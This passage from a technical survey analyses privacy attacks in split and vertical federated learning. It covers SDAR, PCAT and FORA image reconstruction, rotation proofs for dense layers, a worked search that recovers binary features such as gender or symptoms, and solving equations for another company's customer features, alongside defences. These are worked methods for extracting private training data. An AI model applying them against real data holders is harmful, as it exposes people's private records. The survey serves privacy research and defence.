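MSE(r(f̃(X′)), X′) + λ₂·BCE(d₂(r(Z)), 1).

The first term compares the server's own pictures with their reconstructions. The server cannot calculate this term for the private pictures because it does not have them, so it uses the second term to make their reconstructions look like photographs. The second term's factor, λ₂, is only 0.00001.

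Finally, *d₂* minimises

BCE(d₂(r(Z)), 0) + BCE(d₂(X′), 1),

which trains it to distinguish reconstructions of private pictures from the server's real ones. In the plain arrangement, the server also feeds the labels to the decoder and both discriminators.

Zhu and colleagues removed these parts one at a time, with the data holder running 15 of the network's 20 layers. The complete attack had an MSE of 0.0212 on CIFAR-10. The error rose to 0.0234 without *d₂* and to 0.0229 without the labels as an extra input. Without *d₁* it rose to 0.0579, about as bad as filling every picture with the average colour. Nearly all of SDAR's advantage at this depth therefore comes from matching the private hidden values.

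Zhu and colleagues argue that the server's layers, *g*, memorise information about the private pictures and pass it on to the stand-in. But in the same test, with both discriminators removed, the stand-in had only *g* to guide it, and the error was 0.0607. So the weights of *g* were not enough on their own at this depth, although they may still help when the server also matches the hidden values. Zhu and colleagues did not test SDAR without *g*, which would have shown how much the weights help.

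### What SDAR recovered

The main tests used four collections of photographs: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (pictures the same size as CIFAR-10's, in 100 classes), Tiny ImageNet (64 by 64 pixels) and STL-10 (96 by 96 pixels). Zhu and colleagues gave half of each to the data holder and half to the server. The networks were ResNet-20, a widely used design in which shortcuts carry values past some of the layers, and PlainNet-20, the same network without shortcuts. Both have nine blocks of layers, and the split level is the number of blocks on the data holder's side. The researchers stopped at level 7 in the main tests because at higher levels the data holder would have more weights than the server.

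The following errors are for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 in the plain arrangement, averaged over five runs. They come from the corrected version of the paper, which replaced the 2025 conference version. The network's design determines the number of hidden values per picture.

| Level | Data holder's layers | Hidden values | SDAR | PCAT | UnSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 8,192 | 0.0084 | 0.0237 | 0.0667 |
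| 5 | 11 | 8,192 | 0.0118 | 0.0337 | 0.0673 |
| 6 | 13 | 8,192 | 0.0140 | 0.0382 | 0.0679 |
| 7 | 15 | 4,096 | 0.0212 | 0.0568 | 0.0663 |

SDAR's reconstructions were nearly perfect at level 4 and still clearly recognisable at level 7. They were only slightly worse than those of the hijacking attack from *Unleashing the Tiger*. This is the most worrying result for data holders, because checks such as SplitOut detect the hijacking attack but not SDAR. SDAR is also fast. Training and attack together took about 0.17 seconds per batch at level 7, or less than an hour for the whole run.

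Zhu and colleagues emphasise that SDAR's error at level 7 was 63% lower than PCAT's, which is the largest gap among the eight combinations of network and dataset they tested. The smallest was 31%, for PlainNet-20 on Tiny ImageNet. They wrote their own version of PCAT because Gao and Zhang had not published their code. In describing this version, Zhu and colleagues mention the label matching and the late start but not the final adjustment of each picture. SDAR is very probably the stronger attack, but the margin is uncertain. Neither the SDAR paper nor the FORA paper tests the other's attack, and nobody else seems to have compared the two directly.

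A U-shaped split raised SDAR's error at level 7 only from 0.0212 to 0.0247. The researchers tried several settings for each network and collection in this arrangement and reported the best result. A real server could not calculate which setting had the lowest error, but it could run them all and look at the reconstructed images.

SDAR still worked fairly well with a smaller auxiliary set. With a twentieth as many pictures as the data holder, the error on CIFAR-10 at level 7 was 0.0297. The error for the harder combination of PlainNet-20 and Tiny ImageNet rose more, from 0.0419 to 0.0650. Leaving classes out of the auxiliary set had a similar effect. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-20's error was 0.0220 with all 100 classes, 0.0231 with five missing and 0.0329 with ten missing. SDAR cannot use auxiliary pictures from classes that the data holder does not have, because *g* has no output for their labels.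 FORA does not have this restriction.

Zhu and colleagues also tested a server that did not know the architecture of *f*, and its error at level 7 was 0.0258. This is limited evidence that an attacker can succeed without knowing the architecture, because the server's stand-in was the data holder's network without its shortcuts and so still had the right number and sizes of main layers. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* gives better evidence. Its stand-ins had a different design from the networks under attack, and switching to another design made little difference.

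When there are several data holders, they take turns updating the layers that the server has to imitate. Zhu and colleagues divided the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet among ten data holders, with no class shared, and the error rose from 0.0300 to 0.0419. They still considered the reconstructed pictures acceptable, and they note that the server knows whose batch it is receiving and can choose suitable auxiliary pictures for each data holder.

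### Depth and width

In these tests, deeper cuts leaked less. The usual explanation is that later layers keep what matters for the task and discard the rest. For example, a network can recognise a ship without the exact colour of the sky. But part of the protection may instead come from sending fewer hidden values. Their number per picture falls by half between levels 6 and 7 of ResNet-20, and SDAR's error increased most between those levels in six of the eight combinations of network and collection.

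The tests of width support this. Zhu and colleagues tested networks with twice and half the usual number of filters in each layer. A filter is a small pattern detector that the network slides across the picture, and each one produces its own grid of hidden values. Doubling the filters at level 7 therefore increases the hidden values per picture from 4,096 to 8,192, while halving them leaves 2,048, fewer than the 3,072 numbers in the picture. The wider networks leaked more, except for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, where extra width made little difference, perhaps because the normal width already preserved enough. This casts doubt on some earlier results. On CIFAR-10, for example, Gao and Zhang had tested PCAT on a network with up to 512 filters per layer and at most four convolutional layers on the data holder's side, a setup that makes an attack easier.

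In Gao and Zhang's own comparison, however, reconstruction was less accurate when the network had more filters. On Tiny ImageNet, their reconstruction error was 0.0362 for the basic network, 0.0339 for a deeper one and 0.0398 for one with more filters. These differences are small, and the wider network seems to have had the same number of filters as the basic one just before the cut. If so, the server received no additional hidden values, and both papers' results could be explained by the width at the cut.

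Leakage also falls unevenly with depth. In the FORA tests on CIFAR-10, the similarity was 0.622 at the third cut and 0.030 at the fourth. On faces, it dropped one cut earlier, from 0.476 at the second to 0.191 at the third, and the fourth cut did not improve privacy further. *BettiSplit* (2026) likewise finds that the risk changes sharply between layers and that depth alone does not predict it. A rule such as "keep at least ten layers" is therefore unsafe, and a data holder would have to test its own network at the cut it plans to use.

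Even such a test has limits, because an attack can fail even when the information is there. FORA recovered almost nothing at its fourth cut on CIFAR-10, but SDAR recovered good images from the same dataset after they had passed through 15 layers of a different network. Zhu and colleagues also tested SDAR with the cut at level 9, where the data holder computes every layer except the last and the server has only 650 weights. The attack's error was still falling when training ended.

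### Attacks with generative models

UnSplit uses no information about what pictures normally look like, but a generative model can provide it. The server then searches only among pictures that the model can produce, rather than all possible pixel values. FORA combined its stand-in with StyleGAN, a network that generates faces, and obtained better reconstructions of the celebrities.

More recent attacks use stronger generators. *DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025) uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, and guides those steps with the hidden values. It reconstructed pictures from deep layers of large, general-purpose vision models, on which there had been little research. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) presents a related attack that uses a generative adversarial network, the same type of model as StyleGAN.

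Both concern split inference, in which the network has finished training and *f* no longer changes. Zhu and colleagues regard this as an easier target than training, where the server has to follow a function that changes with every batch, and Cihangiroglu and colleagues also treat it as a separate problem. The attacker's abilities differ between the two settings as well. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* describes a class of attacks that train a decoder on pairs of inputs and outputs from the data holder's own layers, but an honest-but-curious server has no such pairs. A server with a good stand-in for *f* could use that instead, as FORA did with StyleGAN, so better generators will probably make the training-time attacks stronger too.

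Some attacks that researchers call "semi-honest" are not strictly passive. Shabbir and colleagues describe one in which the server trains a generator and injects its fake samples into the learning process, which violates the protocol.

A generator also makes the results harder to judge. If the hidden values do not determine the shape of a person's eyes, the generator will fill in a plausible shape, so a sharp, convincing picture may still show the wrong person. Sharpness alone is therefore poor evidence of leakage, and researchers have to compare the reconstruction with the original.

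### Small photographs and familiar data

The largest images in the SDAR tests were 96 by 96 pixels, far smaller than a medical scan. At level 7, the error was 0.0340 on those images and 0.0212 on CIFAR-10, although the two datasets differ in more than image size. Zhu and colleagues print the best of five attempts as their sample reconstructions, so the average errors are a better guide to typical results.

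*DiffusedSplitFed* (2026) tests medical images, including photographs of skin lesions, and reports recognisable reconstructions from an unprotected system. But its attacker trained on hidden values together with the original images. The result shows that the hidden values contained enough information to rebuild the images, but not that a server without the originals could do so.

In almost every test, the auxiliary data closely resembled the private data. SDAR's server had half of the same collection, and CINIC-10 is an extension of CIFAR-10 with the same classes. The attacks did worse when the auxiliary pictures came from a separately assembled collection. PCAT's stand-in classified less accurately, and FORA's similarity score on faces was much lower. Photographs of different subjects also have a lot in common, so pictures of birds and cats can help to recover a picture of a truck.

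Finally, all these networks begin with convolutional layers, which preserve the layout of a picture. Each hidden value depends on a small patch of pixels and has a matching position in the grid, so a decoder does not have to learn which hidden values belong to which part of the picture. A dense layer loses this layout because every output mixes all the inputs. UnSplit fails on dense layers, and SPNN's two companies use a dense layer to combine their tables.

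## When a dense first layer hides the inputs, and when it does not

Mathematics partly explains why UnSplit fails on dense layers. Suppose a customer has two features, x = (3, 4), and the data holder's layer has one output with weights W = (1, 2). The server receives 3·1 + 4·2 = 11. It would also receive 11 if the features were (4, −3) and the weights (2, −1), since 4·2 + (−3)·(−1) = 11.

Training does not help the server tell the two cases apart, even though the weights change in every round and the features do not. Suppose the server returns a gradient of 1 and the learning rate is 0.01. Each weight then falls by 0.01 times its feature, so the weights (1, 2) become (0.97, 1.96) and the weights (2, −1) become (1.96, −0.97). The next hidden value is 10.75 in both cases, and the hidden values stay equal however long training lasts.

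### Rotations that the server cannot see

The point (4, −3) is the point (3, 4) after a quarter turn, and the weights have made the same turn. Semenov, Pichugin and colleagues (2024), in *Just a Simple Transformation is Enough for Data Protection*, prove that this works for any number of features and any rotation. Let X be the private table, with one row per record, and let U be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or mirrors the records without changing their lengths or the angles between them. Its transpose Uᵀ undoes it. If the data holder had the table XU and the starting weights UᵀW, the server would receive

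XU · UᵀW = XW,

the same hidden values as before. It would therefore return the same gradient G. With the real data, the new weights are W − γXᵀG, where γ is the learning rate. With the rotated data they are

UᵀW − γ(XU)ᵀG = Uᵀ(W − γXᵀG),

which is the real result, rotated. So the hidden values agree in the next round too, and by induction in every round. The proof works for batches of any size and for layers that add a constant to each output. Further layers after the dense one make no difference, because they receive the same numbers either way.

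Ye, Jiang and colleagues had proved the same result by 2022 in *Feature Reconstruction Attacks and Countermeasures of DNN Training in Vertical Federated Learning*. Their version also covers a malicious server that returns invented gradients. A server that knows nothing about the data cannot tell X from XU, however much computing power it has.

The result is exact for plain gradient descent and for variants whose steps are weighted sums of past gradients. It fails for Adam, a very common training method that divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Semenov and colleagues showed this, correcting Ye and colleagues, who thought their theorem extended to Adam. Adam's first step moves every weight that has a gradient by the full learning rate, whatever the gradient's size. In the example above, with features (3, 4) and a learning rate of 0.01, the weights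 go from (1, 2) to (0.99, 1.99) and the hidden value falls from 11 to 10.93. Another rotation turns the features into (5, 0) and the weights into (2.2, 0.4), which also give 11. The second weight now has no gradient and does not move, so the hidden value falls only to 10.95, and a server that sees 10.93 can rule out (5, 0).

Semenov and colleagues respond by proving that Adam still reaches the same lowest loss on rotated data, provided the loss function meets certain conditions. This helps a data holder that wants to rotate its data but fears losing accuracy. The proof does not restore the privacy guarantee, which depends on the server receiving identical numbers.

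The server must also not know the starting weights. Knowing how the data holder chose them is harmless if they came from a normal distribution, since the rotated weights are then exactly as likely as the real ones. But if the layer comes from a public model, the server knows the weights themselves, and it can usually solve for X in the first round if the layer has at least as many outputs as inputs. Semenov and colleagues propose that the data holder multiply its table by a secret rotation U before training, so that the server recovers only XU. *Privacy Against Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) had already suggested this for a simpler model.

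Semenov and colleagues extend the argument to deeper networks. If the last layer before the cut is dense, the values that enter it can be rotated in the same way, so the server cannot determine them exactly. This protection is weaker than it sounds, because the private inputs are the same with or without the rotation and only the values between two of the data holder's layers differ. A server with a decoder that turns hidden values directly into inputs, as in FORA or SDAR, does not need those intermediate values.

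### Tests on pictures

A convolutional layer does not allow such rotations, because a general rotation mixes every pixel with every other, and a filter that covers only a small patch cannot undo that. Semenov and colleagues therefore suspected that reconstruction attacks had succeeded because researchers tested them on convolutional networks. They ran UnSplit against data holders with a single dense or convolutional layer, using handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and CIFAR-10. The dense version for CIFAR-10 was an MLP-Mixer, a network that applies dense layers to patches of a picture.

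Besides the mean squared error, they report the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of two sets of pictures. A lower FID means the reconstructions, as a group, look more like the originals. The errors below are for normalised pictures and are not on the same scale as those for SDAR.

| Collection | First layer | MSE, pictures | MSE, hidden values | FID | Network's accuracy |
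|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | dense | 0.27 | 0.00000003 | 394 | 98.42% |
| MNIST | convolutional | 0.05 | 0.02 | 261 | 98.68% |
| Fashion-MNIST | dense | 0.19 | 0.00004 | 361 | 88.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST | convolutional | 0.37 | 0.04 | 169 | 89.23% |
| CIFAR-10 | MLP-Mixer | 1.398 | 0.000006 | 423 | 89.29% |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional | 0.056 | 0.004 | 455 | 93.61% |

The evidence from the hidden values fits the theory best. With a dense first layer, UnSplit found pictures whose hidden values almost perfectly matched those of the real pictures, but the pictures themselves were wrong. We would expect this if many different inputs fit the server's data equally well.

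The other measures are less consistent. On Fashion-MNIST, the mean squared error was lower for the dense layer, which would mean that it leaked more. Semenov and colleagues attribute this to differences in the background pixels and consider FID the better measure. But on CIFAR-10, FID was higher for the convolutional layer (455, against 423 for the dense layer), which would also mean that the dense layer leaked more. Each measure therefore contradicts the claim on one of the three datasets.

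UnSplit is also a weak attack. Semenov and colleagues could not reproduce its results at deeper cuts using the published code, so they gave the data holder only one layer. Zhu and colleagues had similar trouble.

Dense layers also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than four points. On the two simpler datasets, the dense network needed 2.9 million weights to come close to the accuracy of a convolutional network with 45,278. A much smaller dense network also resisted the attack, but its accuracy fell to 92.6% on digits and 83.8% on clothing.

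The hijacking attack, in which the server returns false gradients, also failed against dense layers. The attacker's decoder worked well on public pictures, but the data holder's hidden values collapsed onto a few classes, so most reconstructions showed the wrong thing. The theorem cannot explain this failure, because it assumes a server that knows nothing about the data, and a hijacking server has auxiliary pictures. The attack depends on training two networks against each other, which often fails for reasons unrelated to privacy. Semenov and colleagues did not test passive attacks that learn from auxiliary pictures, such as PCAT.

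### What training reveals about a rotated table

A server that cannot determine the rotation may still learn everything else. If the same records go through the layer in every round, the weights change by −γXᵀG(t), and the hidden values obey

H(t+1) = H(t) − γ·X·Xᵀ·G(t).

Semenov and colleagues use this relation inside their proofs. The consequences that follow are this report's own derivation.

X·Xᵀ is the table of inner products between records. The entry for two customers is the sum of the products of their matching features. The entry for a customer paired with himself is the sum of his squared features, which the server can calculate as in the earlier SPNN example. Here, dividing the drop of 0.25 by 0.01 gives 25.

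With many customers, each round gives the server weighted sums of inner products, where the weights are the entries of G(t). Enough different sums determine the whole table. If every record has *d* features, *d* suitably different columns of gradients are sufficient, however many customers there are. A layer with *k* outputs supplies at most *k* columns per round, so the server needs at least *d*/*k* rounds. In practice it would need more, because gradients from neighbouring rounds are similar and rounding errors obscure small differences.

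The server cannot learn more than this from plain gradient descent. The equation gives all later hidden values from H(1), the inner products and the gradients, so later rounds contain no further information about X.

Inner products alone can reveal sensitive information. The server can use them to compute the distance between any two customers' records, and so find duplicates, close matches and groups. If a clinic's table has a 1 for each symptom a patient has and a 0 for each symptom they don't, the squared length of a record is the patient's number of symptoms, and the inner product of two records is the number of symptoms the two patients share.

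### How a server can find the rotation

The server can use the inner products to compute a table that equals the private one except for an unknown rotation. Because the rotation is the same for every customer, a little outside knowledge can expose all of their data at once.

Suppose the server knows that two of the customers have the records (1, 0) and (0, 1). The inner products of these records with the third customer's unknown record, (3, 4), are 3 and 4, which are that customer's features. The server can recover them from changes in the third customer's hidden value during training. If a round uses only the record (1, 0), with a gradient of 1, the first weight falls by 0.01 and the hidden value falls from 11 to 10.97. Dividing the drop of 0.03 by 0.01 gives 3. A similar round with (0, 1) lowers the value by a further 0.04, which gives 4.

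Liu, Giannella and Kargupta, in *An Attacker’s View of Distance Preserving Maps for Privacy Preserving Data Mining*, studied this problem in 2006 for organisations that publish their data in rotated form. If the attacker knows as many linearly independent records as there are features, it recovers the entire table exactly. With fewer known records it has to guess, and its chances depend on where the target lies. Take a table with three features and an attacker who knows one record. The probability of guessing another record *x* to within a relative error ε is

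(2/π)·arcsin(ε·‖x‖ / 2D),

where ‖x‖ is the record's length and D its distance from the line through the origin and the known record. For a record of length 5 at a distance of 4, the chance of coming within 10% is 4%. At a distance of 1 it is 16%, and below 0.25 success is certain. The attacker can calculate D from the rotated data, so it knows which customers are the easiest targets.

The attacker may also be able to recover the data without any private record if it has a sample of similar people. Liu and colleagues first find the directions in which the sample varies most, then do the same for the rotated table. These directions rotate with the data, so matching the two sets reveals the rotation, except that each direction could point either way. This leaves 2^d combinations for d features, and they use a statistical test to choose the one that makes the two datasets most alike. They tried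 this on 32,561 census records with three features (age, education and weekly working hours), using a separate sample 5% as large, and the recovered values were very close to the originals. The method fails if the data vary equally in all directions, and it is slow when there are many features because there are so many combinations to test.

Most attacks on split learning assume that the attacker has such a sample as auxiliary data. The rotation theorem therefore gives little assurance against the usual attacker, who knows what kind of customers the companies have. General knowledge about the features may also help the attacker. Independent component analysis separates mixed signals by assuming that the original signals are statistically independent and not normally distributed. *Practical Lossless Federated Singular Vector Decomposition over Billion-Scale Data* (2021) treats it as the best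 known attack on masked tables. *Cocktail Party Attack* (2022) applies the method to the gradients of a dense layer, which are weighted sums of the inputs, much as a microphone at a party records a weighted sum of voices.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already attacked dense layers directly in *UIFV*, half a year before Semenov and colleagues called them resistant. *UIFV* gives the data holder three dense layers and tests the attacks on bank, census and credit card records. In one attack, a party that follows the protocol trains a stand-in on auxiliary records, guided by its own part of the network, much as PCAT does. In another, it has obtained a few of the private records, perhaps from an employee, and trains a decoder on these and their hidden values. Yang and colleagues conclude that the leakage is severe. Their results are compatible with the theorem, because it assumes an attacker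 without the kind of knowledge that both of these attackers have.

### Features that can only be 0 or 1

Ye and colleagues show that an attacker without other people's records can sometimes succeed just by knowing that some features are binary, such as gender or whether a patient has a fever. Almost every rotation would turn a column of zeros and ones into fractions, so the server can search for the few that do not.

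Suppose four customers have the following features and the layer has two outputs. The first is twice the loan feature plus the number of purchases, and the second is the loan feature plus the number of purchases.

| Customer | Has a loan | Purchases | First hidden value | Second hidden value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

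The server sees only the last two columns. It looks for a weighted sum of them that is 0 or 1 for every customer. There are infinitely many weighted sums, but the server can fix the answers for two customers and calculate the rest:

1. It guesses that customer 1 has a 1 and customer 2 a 0. Only one weighted sum gives these answers, the first hidden value minus the second. For customers 3 and 4 this sum is 1 and 0, so the guess survives.
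2. It guesses 0 and 1. The weights must then be −0.8 and 1, and customer 3 gets −0.2, which is impossible.
3. It guesses 1 and 1. The weights must be 0.2 and 0, and customer 3 gets 0.8, which is also impossible.

The surviving column (1, 0, 1, 0) shows who has a loan. With *d* features, the server has to try about 2^d patterns of 0s and 1s for *d* customers, however many customers there are in total. More customers make the result more certain because a wrong guess has to pass more checks.

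Ye and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a column exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the table. They prove it by translating exact cover, a problem already known to be hard, into this one. Exact cover asks whether one can choose sets from a collection so that every element belongs to exactly one chosen set. But NP-hardness concerns the worst cases and large tables, and with 12 features there are only 4,096 patterns to try.

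Ye and colleagues tested the attack on six public datasets with between 5,434 and 581,012 records. The party under attack had 6 to 12 features, and the first layer had 60 to 200 outputs. After training, the attacker took the hidden values of all records and recovered every binary feature with 100% accuracy. These included the gender of credit card holders and all 12 symptoms in a table of possible COVID patients. In a dataset on forests, four of the binary features were the one-hot encoding of a single category, so each record had a 1 in exactly one of the four columns. The search found these columns and all their sums, 15 vectors in total, which is enough to reconstruct the category.

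The attack works only if the server receives the first layer's output before any non-linear function is applied, and the layer has at least as many independent outputs as there are features. Adding a constant in the layer does not stop the attack, because the attacker can subtract one customer's hidden values from everyone else's. Using two values other than 0 and 1 for the feature does not stop it either, because the attacker can search for those values instead. Semenov and colleagues concede that their own approach may not protect language models, whose inputs also come from a limited set of possibilities.

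Adding random noise to the hidden values makes the equations inexact, so Ye and colleagues replaced them with a regression that looks for the closest binary column. On the forest data, moderate noise (a standard deviation of 0.3) left the attack 92.0% accurate and reduced the network's accuracy from 95.3% to 88.8%. On the credit data, the same noise reduced the attack's accuracy to 53.4% and the network's by only half a percentage point. A data holder would have trouble choosing the right amount of noise without first trying the attack on its own system.

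Ye and colleagues' own defence leads the attacker to a fake feature. The data holder compresses its d features into d − 1 numbers, so the real binary columns are no longer exact weighted sums of the hidden values. It then adds a column of random zeros and ones. The attacker's search returns this random column, which matches a real feature about half the time.

A single false column is not enough, because an attacker who has found it can select only the customers with a 0 in that column, for whom it has no effect, and search again. This recovered a real feature with 93.8% accuracy on the bank data and 97.7% on the credit data. Ye and colleagues therefore add so many false columns that almost no two customers share the same false values, which takes 16 columns for the bank's 41,188 customers. The network's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 89.8% on the bank data and from 70.2% to 67.3% on a monkeypox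 dataset, while training took about a tenth longer. They tested the defence on hidden values from only one set of weights. A server that observes all of training receives many different compressions of the same features, and combining them might restore what any single one removes.

### Applying the results to SPNN

The first layer of SPNN fits the conditions of the rotation theorem well. It is dense and linear, the server receives its output before any non-linear function is applied, and Zhou and colleagues used plain gradient descent when they compared SPNN's accuracy with other systems'. The theorem applies to the merged table, so the unknown rotation mixes the features of both companies.

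For the fraud data, the layer turns 28 features into 8 hidden values. After one pass, even a server that knew the weights would have only 8 equations for each customer's 28 unknown features. But the weights change during training, so each pass gives the server 8 new equations per customer, for a total of 32 after four passes. The unknowns are the 28 features per customer and the 224 starting weights, which are the same for everyone. With 56 or more customers, the server has at least as many equations as unknowns.

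Counting equations makes the features look safe after one pass, when the server has only begun to collect information, and exposed after four, although the theorem guarantees that no number of passes can determine the rotation. A rotation in 28 dimensions has 28·27/2 = 378 free numbers, whereas the training table has about 228,000 transactions and 6.4 million entries. In the worst case for the companies, the server lacks only those 378 numbers, and it could calculate them from 28 independent known transactions.

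The worst case may be hard to reach. The server would have to recognise the same transaction in different passes, which the companies could hinder by shuffling. SPNN's arithmetic also rounds to 16 binary digits after the point, or steps of about 0.000015. With a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 5,000, as in the speed tests, one transaction typically changes another's hidden value by much less than one step in a single round, so the server would have to compare passes far enough apart for many small changes to add up. Zhou and colleagues did not test this kind of attack.

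The noise that Zhou and colleagues recommend adding during training is normally distributed and equally strong in all directions, so it preserves the rotation's protection. It also obscures the inner products, but only partly. The update rule implies that the noise in a customer's hidden value has a variance equal to the learning rate times the squared length of the customer's feature vector. For the features (3, 4) and a learning rate of 0.01, the variance is 0.25. With enough observations, the server could in principle estimate the squared length from the noise itself.

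The search for binary features would fail on both of SPNN's datasets. The fraud data needed no one-hot encoding, so it may have no binary columns to find. In the distress data, encoding expanded 83 features into 556, at least 474 of them binary. The layer turns the 556 features into 400 hidden values, which are too few for the attack in a single pass. Two or more passes might provide enough, but the search would then have to try up to 2^556 patterns, which is far too many. A better method might use the fact that each one-hot group contains exactly one 1.

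A smaller table would have neither defence. If two companies had 20 features between them and one was the customer's gender, the server would need to try only about a million patterns. Combining the companies' outputs cryptographically would not prevent this, because, as Ye and colleagues point out, their attack also works on a sum, with the features of all parties counted together.

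## Inferring features and labels of tabular records

To find out who makes large payments, a server needs only one yes-or-no answer per transaction, not a customer's whole record. Zhou and colleagues tested whether SPNN's hidden values reveal that answer by having an attacker guess whether each transaction's amount in the fraud data was above the median. About half of the amounts are, so an attacker without information would be right about half the time.

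### Guessing whether a payment is large

The attack uses shadow training. The attacker trains an imitation of the real system, the shadow model, on records it already knows. It runs those records through the shadow model, pairs the resulting hidden values with the true amounts, and trains a classifier on the pairs. It then applies the classifier to hidden values from the real system. Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned half of the transactions to the shadow model, a quarter to training and a quarter to testing. Their classifier was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability.

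With ordinary training, the attack reached an AUC of 0.8223. Zhou and colleagues then switched to stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to every update of the weights:

θ ← θ − (α_t/2 · ∂L/∂θ + η_t), with η_t ~ N(0, α_t·I).

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and α_t for the learning rate at step t. The noise η_t is normally distributed and independent for each weight, and its variance equals the learning rate. At the learning rate of 0.001 that Zhou and colleagues give for the fraud data, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.032, while a gradient of 10 moves a weight by 0.005. A single step can therefore be mostly noise. Training still works because the noise partly cancels over many steps, while the effect of a consistent gradient accumulates.

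With SGLD, the attack's AUC fell to 0.5951, not far from guessing, while the network's AUC for detecting fraud rose from 0.9118 to 0.9313. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the noise acted as a regulariser, keeping the network from fitting quirks of the training records. That is possible, but the 0.0195 rise is weak evidence for it, because SPNN's score also rose, oddly, by 0.048 when it had less training data. It scored 0.8637 in their accuracy comparison, where it trained on 80% of the same dataset, and 0.9118 here without noise, where it trained on 25%.

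The fall in the attack's AUC is also hard to interpret because the paper describes the attacker in two ways. It either learns from the shadow model or "somehow gets" amounts from the original dataset along with the matching hidden values. A classifier trained on the shadow model fits that model's first-layer weights, so it works on the real system only if the real weights are similar. Random noise makes the two sets of weights less similar, so the attack could fail even if the real hidden values still contained the amount.

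An attacker who adapted to the noise might do much better. SGLD adds noise to the weights, which all customers share, so in any one round the hidden values are still exact weighted sums of the features. A server that knew the amounts of some real transactions could train a new classifier on that round's hidden values. If the noise had made the weights completely random, and the 28 features were uncorrelated, normally distributed and had equal variance, the layer's eight outputs would preserve on average 8/28 of each feature's variance, enough for an AUC of about 0.75. Real features are less regular, so the true figure could be higher or lower, but the test does not rule out such an attack. The test also covers only one attribute and one very simple classifier.

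Noise on the hidden values themselves is harder to get around. *BVFLMSP* (Kar, Saha and colleagues, 2026) predicts the survival of cancer patients whose clinical and molecular data are in different places. It assumes an honest-but-curious server, and each data holder adds separate noise to every patient's hidden values before sending them. Refitting a classifier does not remove this noise, but averaging may. In *PRIVEE* (2025), which tests a defence against feature inference, an attacker who repeated the same query T times reduced its error roughly in proportion to 1/T. Stronger noise increased the error for a given number of queries, but the error still shrank as queries were repeated. Training resembles repeated querying, although the changing weights make the hidden values harder to average.

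### Working out another company's columns

*Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker that receives only the finished model's weights and its predictions for new customers, and sees no hidden values. The attacker follows the protocol and is the data holder with the labels, such as a bank that uses a fintech company's data to help decide on credit card applications.

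In their example, the model is a logistic regression that sorts applicants into three classes. The bank knows that a customer is 25 and has an income of 2,000. The fintech company knows that she has 8,000 on deposit and usually makes 3 online purchases. The model assigns the three classes probabilities of 0.867, 0.084 and 0.049. The logarithm of the ratio of two such probabilities equals the difference between the two classes' scores, and each score is a weighted sum of the features. After subtracting the part that comes from its own features, the bank has two equations for the deposit *d* and the number of purchases *s*:

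0.0003·d + 0.01·s = 2.434

−0.0002·d + 0.03·s = −1.511

The solution is a deposit of 8,011.8 and 3.046 purchases, and the small errors come from rounding. A model with *c* classes gives the bank *c* − 1 equations (only one for a yes-or-no model), so the bank can recover up to *c* − 1 unknown features exactly.

A neural network does not reduce to such equations, so Luo and colleagues train a generator network *G*. It takes the attacker's own features x and some random numbers r, and outputs a guess at the missing features. The attacker runs the completed record through the joint model *f* and compares the result with the real prediction v. Over *n* customers, the generator minimises

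(1/n)·Σ ℓ(f(x, G(x, r)), v) + Ω,

where ℓ measures the difference between the two predictions and Ω is a penalty for guesses that vary too widely. The generator trains on the same customers it attacks, so the attacker can simply collect predictions for a few weeks. Including the random numbers reduced the reconstruction error by 20%.

Luo and colleagues tested their attacks on four public tables with 20 to 59 features and 30,000 to 58,509 records. The leakage was considerable when the model had many classes or when the two companies' features were strongly correlated. Correlation is a concern for companies that share customers, because features such as income and deposits tend to rise together.

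An outside server could not copy this attack directly, since it lacks the first-layer weights and has no features of its own. But it receives more numbers per customer, with 8 or more hidden values in SPNN's tests compared to the single probability a fraud model predicts.

The hitchhike attack does come from the server's side. *HFIA* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the server's owner has auxiliary data amounting to less than 1% of the total and wants to infer sensitive features of the data holder's records. The attack reaches up to 99% accuracy before training has finished, but this is a best case. The paper also reports that its defence lowers the attack's macro-AUC, the average AUC over a feature's possible values, by more than 20% to about 60%. That implies a macro-AUC of at least 75% without the defence, which is a serious leak but far from perfect inference.

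To defend against the attack, the data holder builds its own shadow models of it, calculates which small changes to the hidden values would most increase their errors, and adds those changes before sending the values to the server. This reduces performance on the main task by less than 5%. The defence depends on the data holder guessing the attacker's method reasonably well.

Data holders can also attack the active party, which holds the labels. In *Stealing Data from Active Party in Vertical Split Learning*, the attacker imitates the server's gradients with a shadow model and uses them to guide a reconstruction of the active party's data. The structural similarity between original and reconstruction was 0.5132 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5877 on CelebA faces, so much of each image was recovered. The tests used only images, and it is unclear how well the method would work on tabular data.

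### Why a wrong row looks like a right one

An attacker who reconstructs a photograph can usually tell by looking whether the attempt failed, but a reconstructed table row such as "age 41, income 32,000, two loans" is equally believable whether or not such a customer exists. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this difficulty in checking reconstructions has made tabular data seem less vulnerable than it is.

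Unlike a researcher, a real attacker can't compare reconstructions with the original records. Diana and colleagues point out that an attack that recovers 10% of the records is a serious threat, but is much less useful if the attacker doesn't know which 10% are correct. They describe an earlier method in which the attacker repeats an attack 10 to 30 times and trusts the features on which the attempts agree most. This is slow, and agreement doesn't prove that the features are correct. Their own solution provides a certificate of correctness, but it requires a malicious server and a different form of collaborative learning, in which the parties share gradients of the weights.

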